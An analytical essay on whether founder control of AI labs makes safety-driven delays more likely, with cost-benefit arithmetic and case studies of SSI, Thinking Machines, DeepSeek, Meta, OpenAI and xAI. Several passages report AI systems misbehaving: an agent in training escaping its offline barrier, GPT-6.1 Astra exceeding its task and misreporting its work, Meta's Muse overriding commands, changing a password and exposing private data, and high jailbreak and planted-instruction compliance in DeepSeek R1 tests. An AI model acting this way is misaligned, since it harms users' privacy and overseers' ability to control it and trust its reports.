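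Delay is worthwhile overall because it avoids $500 million of harm at a cost of $300 million. But the company loses a net $200 million by delaying, so an owner who counts only profit releases the model.

Suppose a controlling founder has 40% of the cash-flow rights, so he bears $80 million of the $200 million cost of delay. Delaying would spare the public $400 million of harm, so he will delay if he values harm to others at more than 20 cents on the dollar. With 12% of the cash-flow rights, a little less than Zuckerberg has at Meta, he bears only $24 million and the threshold falls to 6 cents.

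Being first may also be worth something to him personally, say $100 million in prestige. He shares none of that with other investors, so delay costs him all of it. In general, he delays if

value he puts on each dollar of public harm × $400 million > his share of the cash flow × $200 million + his private benefit from being first.

| Founder's share of cash flow | His part of the company's loss | Threshold for delay | Threshold if being first is worth $100 million to him |
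|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | 50 cents | 75 cents |
| 40% | $80 million | 20 cents | 45 cents |
| 12% | $24 million | 6 cents | 31 cents |

In this example, a smaller stake appears to make the founder more cautious only because delay costs the company money. Suppose instead that the company would bear $400 million of the harm and the public $100 million. Delay would then save the company a net $100 million, so an owner who cared only about profit would wait. A founder who personally gains $100 million from being first may still release. With 40% of the cash flow, he waits only if he values each dollar of public harm at more than 60 cents. With 12%, the threshold rises to 88 cents. The wedge between his control and his share of the cash flow therefore reduces what both caution and haste cost him, because other shareholders bear most of the company's losses.

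Bebchuk and Kastiel apply the same reasoning to SpaceX in *Top IPO, Weak Governance*. Musk gains from an action that benefits him privately as long as the company's loss is smaller than that benefit divided by his share of the company. With a 40% stake, he would accept a company loss of up to $250 million for a private benefit of $100 million. They calculate that he could eventually sell down to about 9.1% and keep control. With that stake, he would accept a loss of about $1.1 billion for the same benefit. They are concerned about a founder who enriches himself at other shareholders' expense, but the same arithmetic applies to one who spends other shareholders' money on protecting the public.

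### What the calculation leaves out

The founder in the example knows that the expected harm is $500 million, but a real founder has to guess, and nobody can make him accept the testers' estimate. If he thinks the harm is a tenth of their estimate, he may release the model no matter how much he cares about the public.

This also leaves out rival labs. A delay may prevent little harm if another lab is about to release a similar model, but much more if other labs would follow the founder's example and wait.

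The formula also ignores the risk of dismissal. A hired chief executive with 1% of the shares would have a threshold of only half a cent, which suggests that hired managers should be the most cautious. In practice, directors could replace a manager who gave up $200 million of the company's money for the public's benefit, or one who released a dangerous model out of vanity.

Frequent small accidents and rare disasters can have the same expected cost. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 billion in damage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $500 million. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the public would bear nearly all the harm from a large enough disaster, and the founder might be among the victims.

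Courts and regulators can change how the harm is divided between the company and the public. If they made the company bear $300 million of the $500 million, it would lose nothing on balance by delaying. Above that amount, even an owner who cared only about profit would wait, though a founder who cared about being first might still release the model.

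## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek

Founder control could make a lab safer by protecting it from commercial pressure, so that it can postpone a product without running out of money or losing its leader. This works only if control does protect the lab and the founder uses that protection for safety rather than for speed, prestige or some other aim. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek allow a rough test of both conditions, because their founders hold control in different ways and depend on other people's money to very different degrees.

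| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founder in charge** | Ilya Sutskever | Mira Murati | Liang Wenfeng |
| **Outside money** | $7–8 billion, including about $5 billion from Nvidia | $2 billion, with about $5 billion more under negotiation in November 2026 | About $4.4 billion, all in June 2026 |
| **Founder's own money** | Unknown | Unknown | About $3 billion in June 2026, on top of High-Flyer's earlier funding |
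| **Reported control terms** | None public | A board vote that outweighs all other directors; founders' shares with 100 votes each | Nearly 90% ownership before June 2026; most outside investors have no votes |
| **Releases** | None confirmed | Tinker, Inkling, Inkling 2 Small | Several open models, including R1 and V4 |

### Safe Superintelligence's promise

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

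Safe Superintelligence's founders promised that their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressures. Fortune (2024) quoted their pledge of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Sutskever did not intend to sell anything before reaching superintelligence. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that he compared the safety he had in mind to nuclear safety rather than to internet companies' content moderation.

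A lab without products can't lose customers or miss sales targets, but it has no revenue, so it depends entirely on investors. SSI also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, according to its website, as quoted in Fortune (2025).

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained the case for insulating a lab from the market. He argued that a lab that competes has to join a race and make difficult trade-offs, whereas a lab that stays out can concentrate on research and emerge only when it is ready. He said he might change the plan if superintelligence took a long time to build, or because the public might need to see powerful AI to understand it. He had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, and he expected even a lab that aimed straight for superintelligence to release it in stages.

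Staying out of the market was therefore the founder's intention, which he could reconsider by himself. His reasons for reconsidering it were not especially commercial. Gradual release may well be safer, since people can find a model's faults while it is still fairly weak. But it also gives SSI something to sell, and an outsider could not easily tell whether safety or revenue had decided the matter.

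### SSI's money and Sutskever's votes

Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and $30 billion in March 2025, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence*. Most later reports put the second valuation at $32 billion. On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) notes that neither company disclosed the amount.

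Other reports also put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion but give different totals for what SSI has raised. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* lists earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion, which with Nvidia's investment make $8 billion, the same total that Singh takes from The Economist. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, possibly because it left out the first round of $1 billion.

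SSI said when it announced the deal that its research had become "worth scaling". Scaling may shorten the time it can go without raising more money. $3 billion can fund a small research team for years, but a lab with ten times the computing power has far larger bills. Globes expects SSI to spend much of Nvidia's money on Nvidia chips.

SSI has not disclosed how many votes Sutskever holds, or whether any of its shares carry extra votes. The reported funding rounds allow a rough estimate of how much outsiders own. If investors paid $1 billion for a fifth of the company in 2024 and $2 billion for a sixteenth in 2025, and Nvidia then added $5 billion to a company still valued at $32 billion, outsiders would now own about 35% in total, after accounting for the dilution of earlier investors in each round.

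On those assumptions, founders and employees hold the other 65%, and outside investors could not outvote them even if every share carried one vote. Sutskever's own stake could still be well under half, and Gross may have kept shares when he left. The investors may also have negotiated board seats or vetoes that don't depend on the size of their stake.

SSI's response to Meta suggests that Sutskever controls the company. Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025, and he refused. SSI's investors may have agreed with him, so the refusal doesn't prove that they couldn't overrule him. Gross, one of SSI's three founders and its chief executive at the time, left for Meta's superintelligence lab that July, and Sutskever took over his job.

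### The model expected in August 2026

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management had invested in SSI, predicted on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to a model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer, but 机器之心 noted that his firm was an investor in SSI and connected the post with Sutskever.

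Globes reported the next day that investors including Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. This is weak evidence, because the report cited only unnamed estimates. Baker's remark is on the record, but it suggests milder pressure. He had set a date for a company he invested in while Sutskever kept silent, and other people began to expect a model. Baker may have wanted to hurry Sutskever, or he may have been promoting his own investment.

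In early August, the forecasting company FutureSearch, which knew of Baker's prediction, gave SSI only an 8% chance of publicly releasing or announcing anything in 2026. It also gave a 42% chance that SSI would have put out nothing by the end of 2028.

It is unconfirmed whether SSI released the model. Singh's article of 22 October 2026 covers SSI's funding and aims but does not mention a release. SSI had published no research by late August, and for most of its existence its website held little more than a mission statement and job listings. Outsiders therefore had no system card or safety framework to read shortly before the expected launch.

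The rumours made a safety report seem especially important. An ordinary language model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while people use it. According to Globes, SSI's model might update its weights while reading a document, and so keep learning after release. A system card would then describe the model only as it was when tested, and what it learned later could weaken its safeguards. Globes adds that earlier attempts at this kind of learning sometimes did weaken safeguards. It says SSI is thought to have solved the problem, but gives no test results.

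SSI shows that a founder can raise billions and go at least two years without selling anything. This insulation from commercial pressure depended partly on confidence in Sutskever, and investors might be less patient when money is harder to raise. There is much less evidence that SSI used the time for safety. An unreleased model cannot harm customers, but employees can misuse it and outsiders can steal it, and SSI has said little publicly about how it would prevent either.

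### Murati's control of Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded in February 2025, never promised to stay out of the market. That July it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones* reports that Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Nvidia took part.

Murati reportedly holds a majority of the board's votes, so the other directors cannot dismiss her. The founders also reportedly hold shares with 100 votes each, so investors cannot elect different directors. If ordinary shares have one vote each, founders who together own just over one share in 101, or about 1% of the company, can outvote all other shareholders.

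Those shares are a less certain protection for Murati than the board vote, because they belong to the founding team and several of its members have left. The company has not disclosed who now votes the departed founders' shares.

She may not have needed such strong terms so far. Investors who put $2 billion into the company at a $12 billion valuation received about a sixth of it. If investors add $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money, the new shares will be about 11% of the company. Investors would then own roughly 26% in total, too little to outvote the founders and employees even if all shares had equal votes. The extra votes would matter more after several more rounds, or if the founders sold many of their shares.

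### Staff and funding at Thinking Machines

Murati's voting control did not stop her colleagues from leaving. In January 2026 two co-founders, chief technology officer Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Cadena 3 lists Lilian Weng as another co-founder who has gone back. By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

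*Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) explains that competitors were offering much higher pay. A young lab usually competes for staff partly by offering shares, which are attractive only if people expect their value to rise. A founder whom investors can't dismiss still has to persuade engineers that the company is succeeding, and a product launch is one of the easiest ways to do that.

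Thinking Machines also needs more money than it can earn. Its main product is Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt AI models to their own data and charges them for the computing they use. Cadena 3 reports that the company's revenue is more than $100 million a year. A $5 billion funding round would equal about 50 years of revenue at that rate.

The reported size of that round changed as reporters learned more. In September 2026 The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put it at $1 billion or more, with the investment firm Accel expected to lead. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relayed a later figure of $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. By 9 November the company was close to completing a $5 billion raise.

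If those reports are right, Nvidia would invest more in this round than Thinking Machines raised in all of 2025. Nvidia would then be a very large investor in both Thinking Machines and SSI, and a supplier that either lab would find hard to replace. It could set conditions before investing, however many votes the founders hold, though it has little commercial reason to insist on caution. How the new round would affect Murati's control is not public.

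The proposed valuation is also below the $50 billion that the company was seeking in late 2025, according to Cadena 3. It is still more than three times the July 2025 figure, so investors had not lost faith in Murati, but her board vote could not make them offer as much as she wanted.

### A delayed release at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A developer can switch off a model that it runs itself, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model.

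On 6 November Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time. At first it offered the model only through Tinker and did not release the weights. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company planned to release the weights the following week, once outside testers had finished safety testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The company said it was applying a policy it had already published, which it called "a safe path to open weights".

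The company showed safety discipline, in the sense used here, by arranging outside tests and holding back the part of the release it could not undo. It also listed weaknesses in the model, including wordy answers, mistakes when many software tools are available, and heightened sensitivity to requests about mental health and user safety.

Customers could use and retrain the model through Tinker before the outside tests were complete, although the company could still watch for abuse and cut off access. The company announced the week it intended to release the weights before it had the final results, so it evidently did not expect the testers to find a serious problem. It is unconfirmed whether the weights came out on time or whether the test results led to any changes.

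The delay also cost Thinking Machines little, because it could charge for the model on Tinker while it waited, and no competitor could download the weights and sell access to the same model. For that week, caution therefore served its financial interest. A delay of several months after a bad test result would have been stronger evidence of safety discipline, particularly while the company was trying to complete a $5 billion funding round.

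### DeepSeek's single backer and its new investors

DeepSeek is the closest of the three to having a single backer. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it took no outside capital for three years. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, he owned nearly 90% of the company before its first funding round in June 2026. He didn't need revenue from customers to fund the company, and he had no investors waiting to sell their shares.

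That arrangement ended when DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang supplied about $3 billion, more than anyone else, but outsiders supplied roughly 60% of the money. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest outside investors. DeepSeek therefore fits the category of labs with one main backer less well than it did before June.

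Liang kept control through a limited partnership, in which one partner makes the decisions and the others supply money in return for part of the profit. Most investors paid into a partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership invested in DeepSeek. These investors have a claim on the company's future profits but no votes, and they agreed not to sell for five years, so they cannot protest by selling either. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify these terms. The Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted describes the partnership and the five-year restriction, citing its own unnamed sources.

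The one reported exception is a Chinese government AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and can sell its stake at any time. Mint reports that the fund had once planned to lead the round. At a $50 billion valuation, its stake is about 0.3%, too small to decide a vote alone. But the Chinese government can influence DeepSeek without owning shares, because it can regulate the company directly.

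On these figures, Liang still has about 83% of the cash-flow rights. If every share carries one vote and he votes the partnership's shares, he has about 91% of the votes. This gap of about 8 percentage points is far smaller than Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

Liang therefore spends mostly his own money when he delays a model, so caution costs him more than it costs the other two. In the earlier example of a delayed release, a founder with 40% of the cash-flow rights would wait if he valued each dollar of public harm at more than 20 cents. With 83%, the threshold rises to about 42 cents. Liang would also bear more of the loss if a dangerous release damaged the company.

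### Commercial pressure on DeepSeek

Liang's complete control of DeepSeek kept his job safe, but he still wanted outside investors' money for research and computing. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* calls the round a reversal of DeepSeek's policy of refusing outside capital. It also reports that American export restrictions keep DeepSeek from buying the most advanced American chips, so securing Chinese ones was a priority.

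Before investors paid, DeepSeek's founder told them his priorities. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that he repeatedly stressed his commitment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. According to The Decoder, he also told them that this research came before short-term profit and that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models. Investors who accepted those terms would have little basis for claiming later that he had misled them.

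Mint reports that some investors pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users. The company has been expanding its teams for AI agents, which could bring in revenue. The investors may have influenced that decision, but Liang may have wanted agents anyway, since they are also a large part of AGI research.

DeepSeek's prices suggest that it was not in a hurry to make money. It made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, which left its price at about an eleventh of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 for input text and about a thirty-fifth for output text. A company under strong pressure to make a profit would probably have charged more, unless it was cutting prices to win customers from competitors.

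### DeepSeek's safety record

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. It published the weights and a technical paper, but the paper had no substantial safety evaluation. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025, and by then DeepSeek had added a safety report.

DeepSeek rated R1's own safeguards as moderate, about the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It found the model much safer when paired with a separate system that filters risky requests and answers. It also warned that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, could lead R1 to give workable instructions for making explosives. Further training by users could remove its safeguards altogether.

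These disclosures were frank, but DeepSeek made them eight months after it had lost the ability to recall the model. Anyone running R1 on their own computers can also leave out the filter that the better results depend on. DeepSeek expanded its account of R1's safety during peer review, so a scientific journal may have obtained information that no investor or customer had.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, published the results of its tests of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. It used a common jailbreak on R1-0528, an updated R1 that it considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious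 instructions planted in the material they were working on.

The American government has a political interest in unfavourable results for Chinese models, but the difference is very large, and DeepSeek had itself warned about jailbreaks. DeepSeek has since released V4, in April 2026, again with open weights. Neither the R1 report nor CAISI's 2025 tests can show how well V4 resists misuse or what testing it had before release.

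DeepSeek faced the least investor pressure of the three labs when it released R1, since it had no outside investors and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned nearly all of it. Thinking Machines was trying to raise $5 billion when it held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small for outside testing. If freedom from investor pressure were the main cause of safety discipline, DeepSeek should have been the lab that waited. The comparison is limited because the releases were almost two years apart and the companies work under different governments. Still, Liang had told investors that he wanted to pursue AGI and publish open models, and having no outside investors had protected those aims.

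## The argument that a controlling founder can afford caution

Some people argue that founder control helps safety because a founder whom nobody can fire is free to give up revenue for the public's sake. Their argument has four premises.

1. Caution costs a lab money.
2. Owners who seek profit punish the people who cost them money.
3. Nobody can remove a controlling founder for being cautious.
4. Some founders want caution enough to bear its cost.

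The argument's conclusion is that founder control makes a lab more likely to practice unilateral caution, which means slowing, limiting or canceling work for safety reasons without waiting for rivals to do the same.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how many controlling founders would choose caution. Suppose one in five would hold back a dangerous model, but the boards and hired executives of two in five other labs would do so. Founder control would then make caution rarer, although it would still help the founders who wanted to be cautious.

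### What caution costs

Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but the model also carried on without permission more often.

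Zuckerberg disagrees. In a post on 15 September, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, he argued that people won't use AI agents that ignore their instructions, and that labs face heavy legal liability for harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote. If he is right, caution is in a lab's commercial interest, so investors would demand it and the lab would not need a founder to protect it from investor pressure.

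His claim is most plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that spends their money without asking. It is much weaker for harm to other people, because a customer who wants instructions for making a weapon will be satisfied if the model supplies them. Caution therefore costs the lab money in the cases that worry safety researchers most, unless courts make the lab pay for the damage.

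### Whether owners punish caution

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to think that public shareholders would interfere with the company's work. According to Gulf News, he ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety, and said he wanted to focus on OpenAI's mission without the challenges of running a newly public company. But OpenAI also had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, which is another good reason to put off a listing.

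Anthropic's flotation is evidence against the premise that investors punish caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development two months before the company went public, and it warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". Investors still valued it at more than $2 trillion. They may have assumed the company would not act on these warnings, since its revenue was growing quickly. A better test would be how investors react to a long delay that visibly reduces a lab's sales, but no large lab has yet imposed one.

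### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors tried to use their legal authority against the wishes of staff and investors, and lost within five days. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking shareholders. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

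Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors brought him back and resigned. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Altman returned, and three of the four left the board.

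Altman's dismissal was probably not a dispute about caution. The law firm WilmerHale investigated it for the new board and concluded that the directors had lost trust in him, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. The episode is better evidence about who holds power at a lab than about what happens to people who try to slow its work.

A controlling founder would have had several advantages over those directors. The directors had to remove a popular leader to change how OpenAI was run, whereas a controlling founder is usually already in charge and can order a delay. Employees and investors who wanted Altman back could press the board to reinstate him, but opponents of a controlling founder can't force a replacement, because nobody else has the votes to appoint one. Founders also tend to have the loyalty of the staff they hired, while most OpenAI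 employees hardly knew the outside directors, who worked part-time.

Money could also make a difference. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing, so its directors could not have rebuilt the company if Microsoft had hired its staff. Musk could use SpaceX's cash and data centres to hire new engineers after a walkout.

Control would not have stopped the walkout. If Sutskever had held most of OpenAI's votes in 2023, nobody could have made him take Altman back, but Microsoft could still have offered jobs to the same 770 people. Mira Murati's board vote at Thinking Machines didn't keep a third of her team from leaving. The argument is right that nobody can remove a controlling founder, but the founder can still end up in charge of a much weaker lab. A founder who wants to hold back a profitable model has to persuade employees, many of whom own shares, that the delay is worthwhile.

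### Caution without a controlling founder

In September 2026 OpenAI twice restricted its own work for safety reasons, although no founder controls it. The first case began on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the barrier meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better precautions.

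The second case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that it performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model.

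Shelving Astra may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The previous version stayed on sale, and OpenAI launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the following day. Customers would have disliked an agent that ignored instructions and misreported its work, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too.

OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian public health portal in June and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. They had also probed American government websites. Regulators, politicians and the public were therefore already watching when OpenAI paused. The pause was still unilateral, because OpenAI did not wait for other labs to stop.

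Anthropic also paused some training. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic is a weaker counterexample than OpenAI because its seven founders can together outvote its public investors and may have had similar protection before it went public. But no single founder could have ordered the pause if the other six objected.

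These cases show that a lab can act cautiously on its own without a controlling founder. They do not refute the claim that control makes such caution more likely, because testing that claim fairly would require comparing labs that face similar dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world and had just had serious accidents with them. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk Is Unleashing SpaceX’s New War Chest* reports that Musk, testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI in the spring, ranked xAI fifth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese open models. A lab in fifth place has less reason to fear that its next model will be able to do something no other model can.

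### Meta's delay of Muse

Muse is an AI agent that can use a person's email, calendar, payment and shopping apps. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. A week later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had held it back "for several months to focus on safety and security". Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

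There is reasonable evidence that the delay happened. Vishal Shah, the Meta vice president responsible for AI products, told Reuters that the company had postponed Muse in April to make it more secure (Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps*, 2026). Shah works for Zuckerberg, but The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, which relies partly on unnamed insiders, also attributes the delay to safety concerns. In tests with Meta's employees, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta still released Muse Spark, the AI model behind the agent, in April.

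Accounts differ on how the delay ended. Three people with knowledge of an August meeting told The Indian Express that Zuckerberg called in his two senior AI executives because Instinct, a 14-employee startup, had an agent that was quickly becoming popular. He reportedly told the executives that Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of the three people said the executives knew of recent test failures, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had prompted the release.

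Employees were still finding serious faults in the week of the launch. One reported that Muse had got around its safeguards and exposed someone's private iCloud photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Shah had said the extra months of work let Muse meet Meta's "minimum bar" for release, though he also acknowledged that it would sometimes make mistakes.

BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal company posts, describes later problems. One employee's agent told him two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that it was sending him another person's information. Another employee received a reminder about a message on Signal, an encrypted service, although she had not knowingly given Muse access. A colleague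 found that Muse could read notifications by default on Android phones.

More than 10 million people had downloaded the app by then. This is some evidence against Zuckerberg's claim that the market punishes unsafe agents, though most users could not have known about employees' internal complaints.

Meta's delay of about five months is the best example so far of a controlling founder accepting a disadvantage for the sake of caution. If the insiders are right, he then ended the delay while his staff still had safety concerns. He reportedly changed his mind because of a competitor, against whom his 61% of the votes gave him no protection. The argument for founder control depends on the pressure to release coming from a lab's owners. When it comes from rivals, a controlling founder feels it too, and may feel it more strongly if he personally wants to be first.

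### Musk's statements about slowing AI

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else who runs a lab. He puts the chance that it will kill all humans at 10% to 20%, and in his 2026 case against OpenAI he testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. These statements suggest that he should be as willing as any controlling founder to make sacrifices for caution.

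In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk had registered xAI earlier that month. He announced it publicly in July and released the first version of its model, Grok, in November. By xAI's own account, that version was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk did not break the letter's terms, but he had started a new AI lab while asking others to pause.

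Musk reacted similarly to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which said that labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He replied within an hour, "Dario is right," but his reply contained no commitment. Altman also agreed, and promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments, on outside evaluators. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, points out that neither Musk nor Altman defended the idea when President Trump rejected it two days later.

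On 24 September Musk predicted that SpaceX would have a model as good as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI in two to three months. When someone objected that those labs might have improved by then, he answered that SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could take the lead in about six months, as Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* reports.

The case for founder control depends on the founder being willing to slow down alone. Musk may sincerely believe that everyone should slow down together and that slowing down alone is useless. Many people hold that view, and nothing he did in September contradicts it, but a founder who holds it is not evidence for founder control.

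### Releases that xAI delayed or limited

xAI often misses its release dates, and Musk often explains why in public. None of the known explanations is about safety.

| Release | What happened | Reason Musk gave |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 | Due in the first quarter of 2026 and still unreleased in November | None known |
| A new model every month, trained from scratch | Promised in June 2026; only Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had followed by late September | None known |
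| Grok 4.8 | Unreleased on 10 November, with a limited rollout to Grok Bot users planned for that week | Rewriting software and cleaning training data |
| Grok Bot | Lower usage limits from about November 2026 | The cost of serving users |

Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish report on Grok 5's repeated delays, mentions no safety concern. Musk's account of Grok 4.8, quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, is entirely about engineering. He did say xAI would start with a small group of users and "see how it goes". That is a sensible precaution whatever the motive, because any faults would affect fewer people.

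xAI has also strengthened Grok's image filters, but only after people had used it to make sexualised pictures. There is no known case up to 4 December 2026 in which it delayed, limited or cancelled a release because of a safety test beforehand. xAI could have shelved a model in private, as any lab could. Musk comments on so many of his lab's delays, however, that his silence about safety is more informative than it would be from a secretive founder like Sutskever.

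Musk could have delayed Grok, since SpaceX had plenty of cash and nobody could dismiss him. A delay might have prevented little harm, though, because better models were already on sale. Musk admitted that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. The availability of better models is a fair defence where the danger comes from a model's capabilities, but it doesn't cover harm from weak safeguards, which a less capable model can cause just as easily.

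Musk may also have a different idea of caution from most safety researchers. Early in 2026, after members of xAI's safety team had left, he dismissed such teams as powerless groups that exist to reassure outsiders and said that safety was everyone's job at xAI. thezvi (2026) describes the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary. A founder who thinks this way could care a great deal about the dangers of AI and still see little value in waiting for test results.

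### Why a founder might race for safety's sake

A founder could also release models quickly because he thinks it is the safer course. Musk made a version of this argument in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI models would inevitably become too capable for people to control, and that this was why his lab had to build them before its competitors. The account comes from The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders, according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026).

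Landymore objected that if nobody can control such an AI, it makes no difference who builds it first. Musk's reasoning could still hold if the first lab to build a very powerful AI can shape its aims before losing control of it, much as parents can influence what their children care about but can't control them as adults. Musk would then want the lab he trusts most to build it first. But he also told the same audience that his AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, which is a simpler motive for hurrying.

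Some invented figures show when racing would reduce the danger. Suppose a founder believes that the first lab to build such an AI decides the outcome. He puts the chance of disaster at 20% if a rival is first and 10% if he is, the two ends of Musk's range. Without racing, he has a 5% chance of being first, and the total risk of disaster is 19.5%. If racing raises his chance of being first to 30%, the total risk falls to 17%.

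However, racing also makes other labs hurry. In this example, racing is the safer choice only if the extra haste adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. If it adds three points, the total risk is 20%, and holding back would have been safer.

The benefit also depends entirely on his belief that his lab is safer than the others. If he put the chance of disaster at 20% for every lab, being first would not reduce the risk, and any extra haste would increase it. His rivals may also trust themselves more than they trust him, and race for the same reason. His chance of being first might then stay at 5% while every lab hurried, leaving the total risk at 22.5%.

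## The argument that a controlling founder escapes correction

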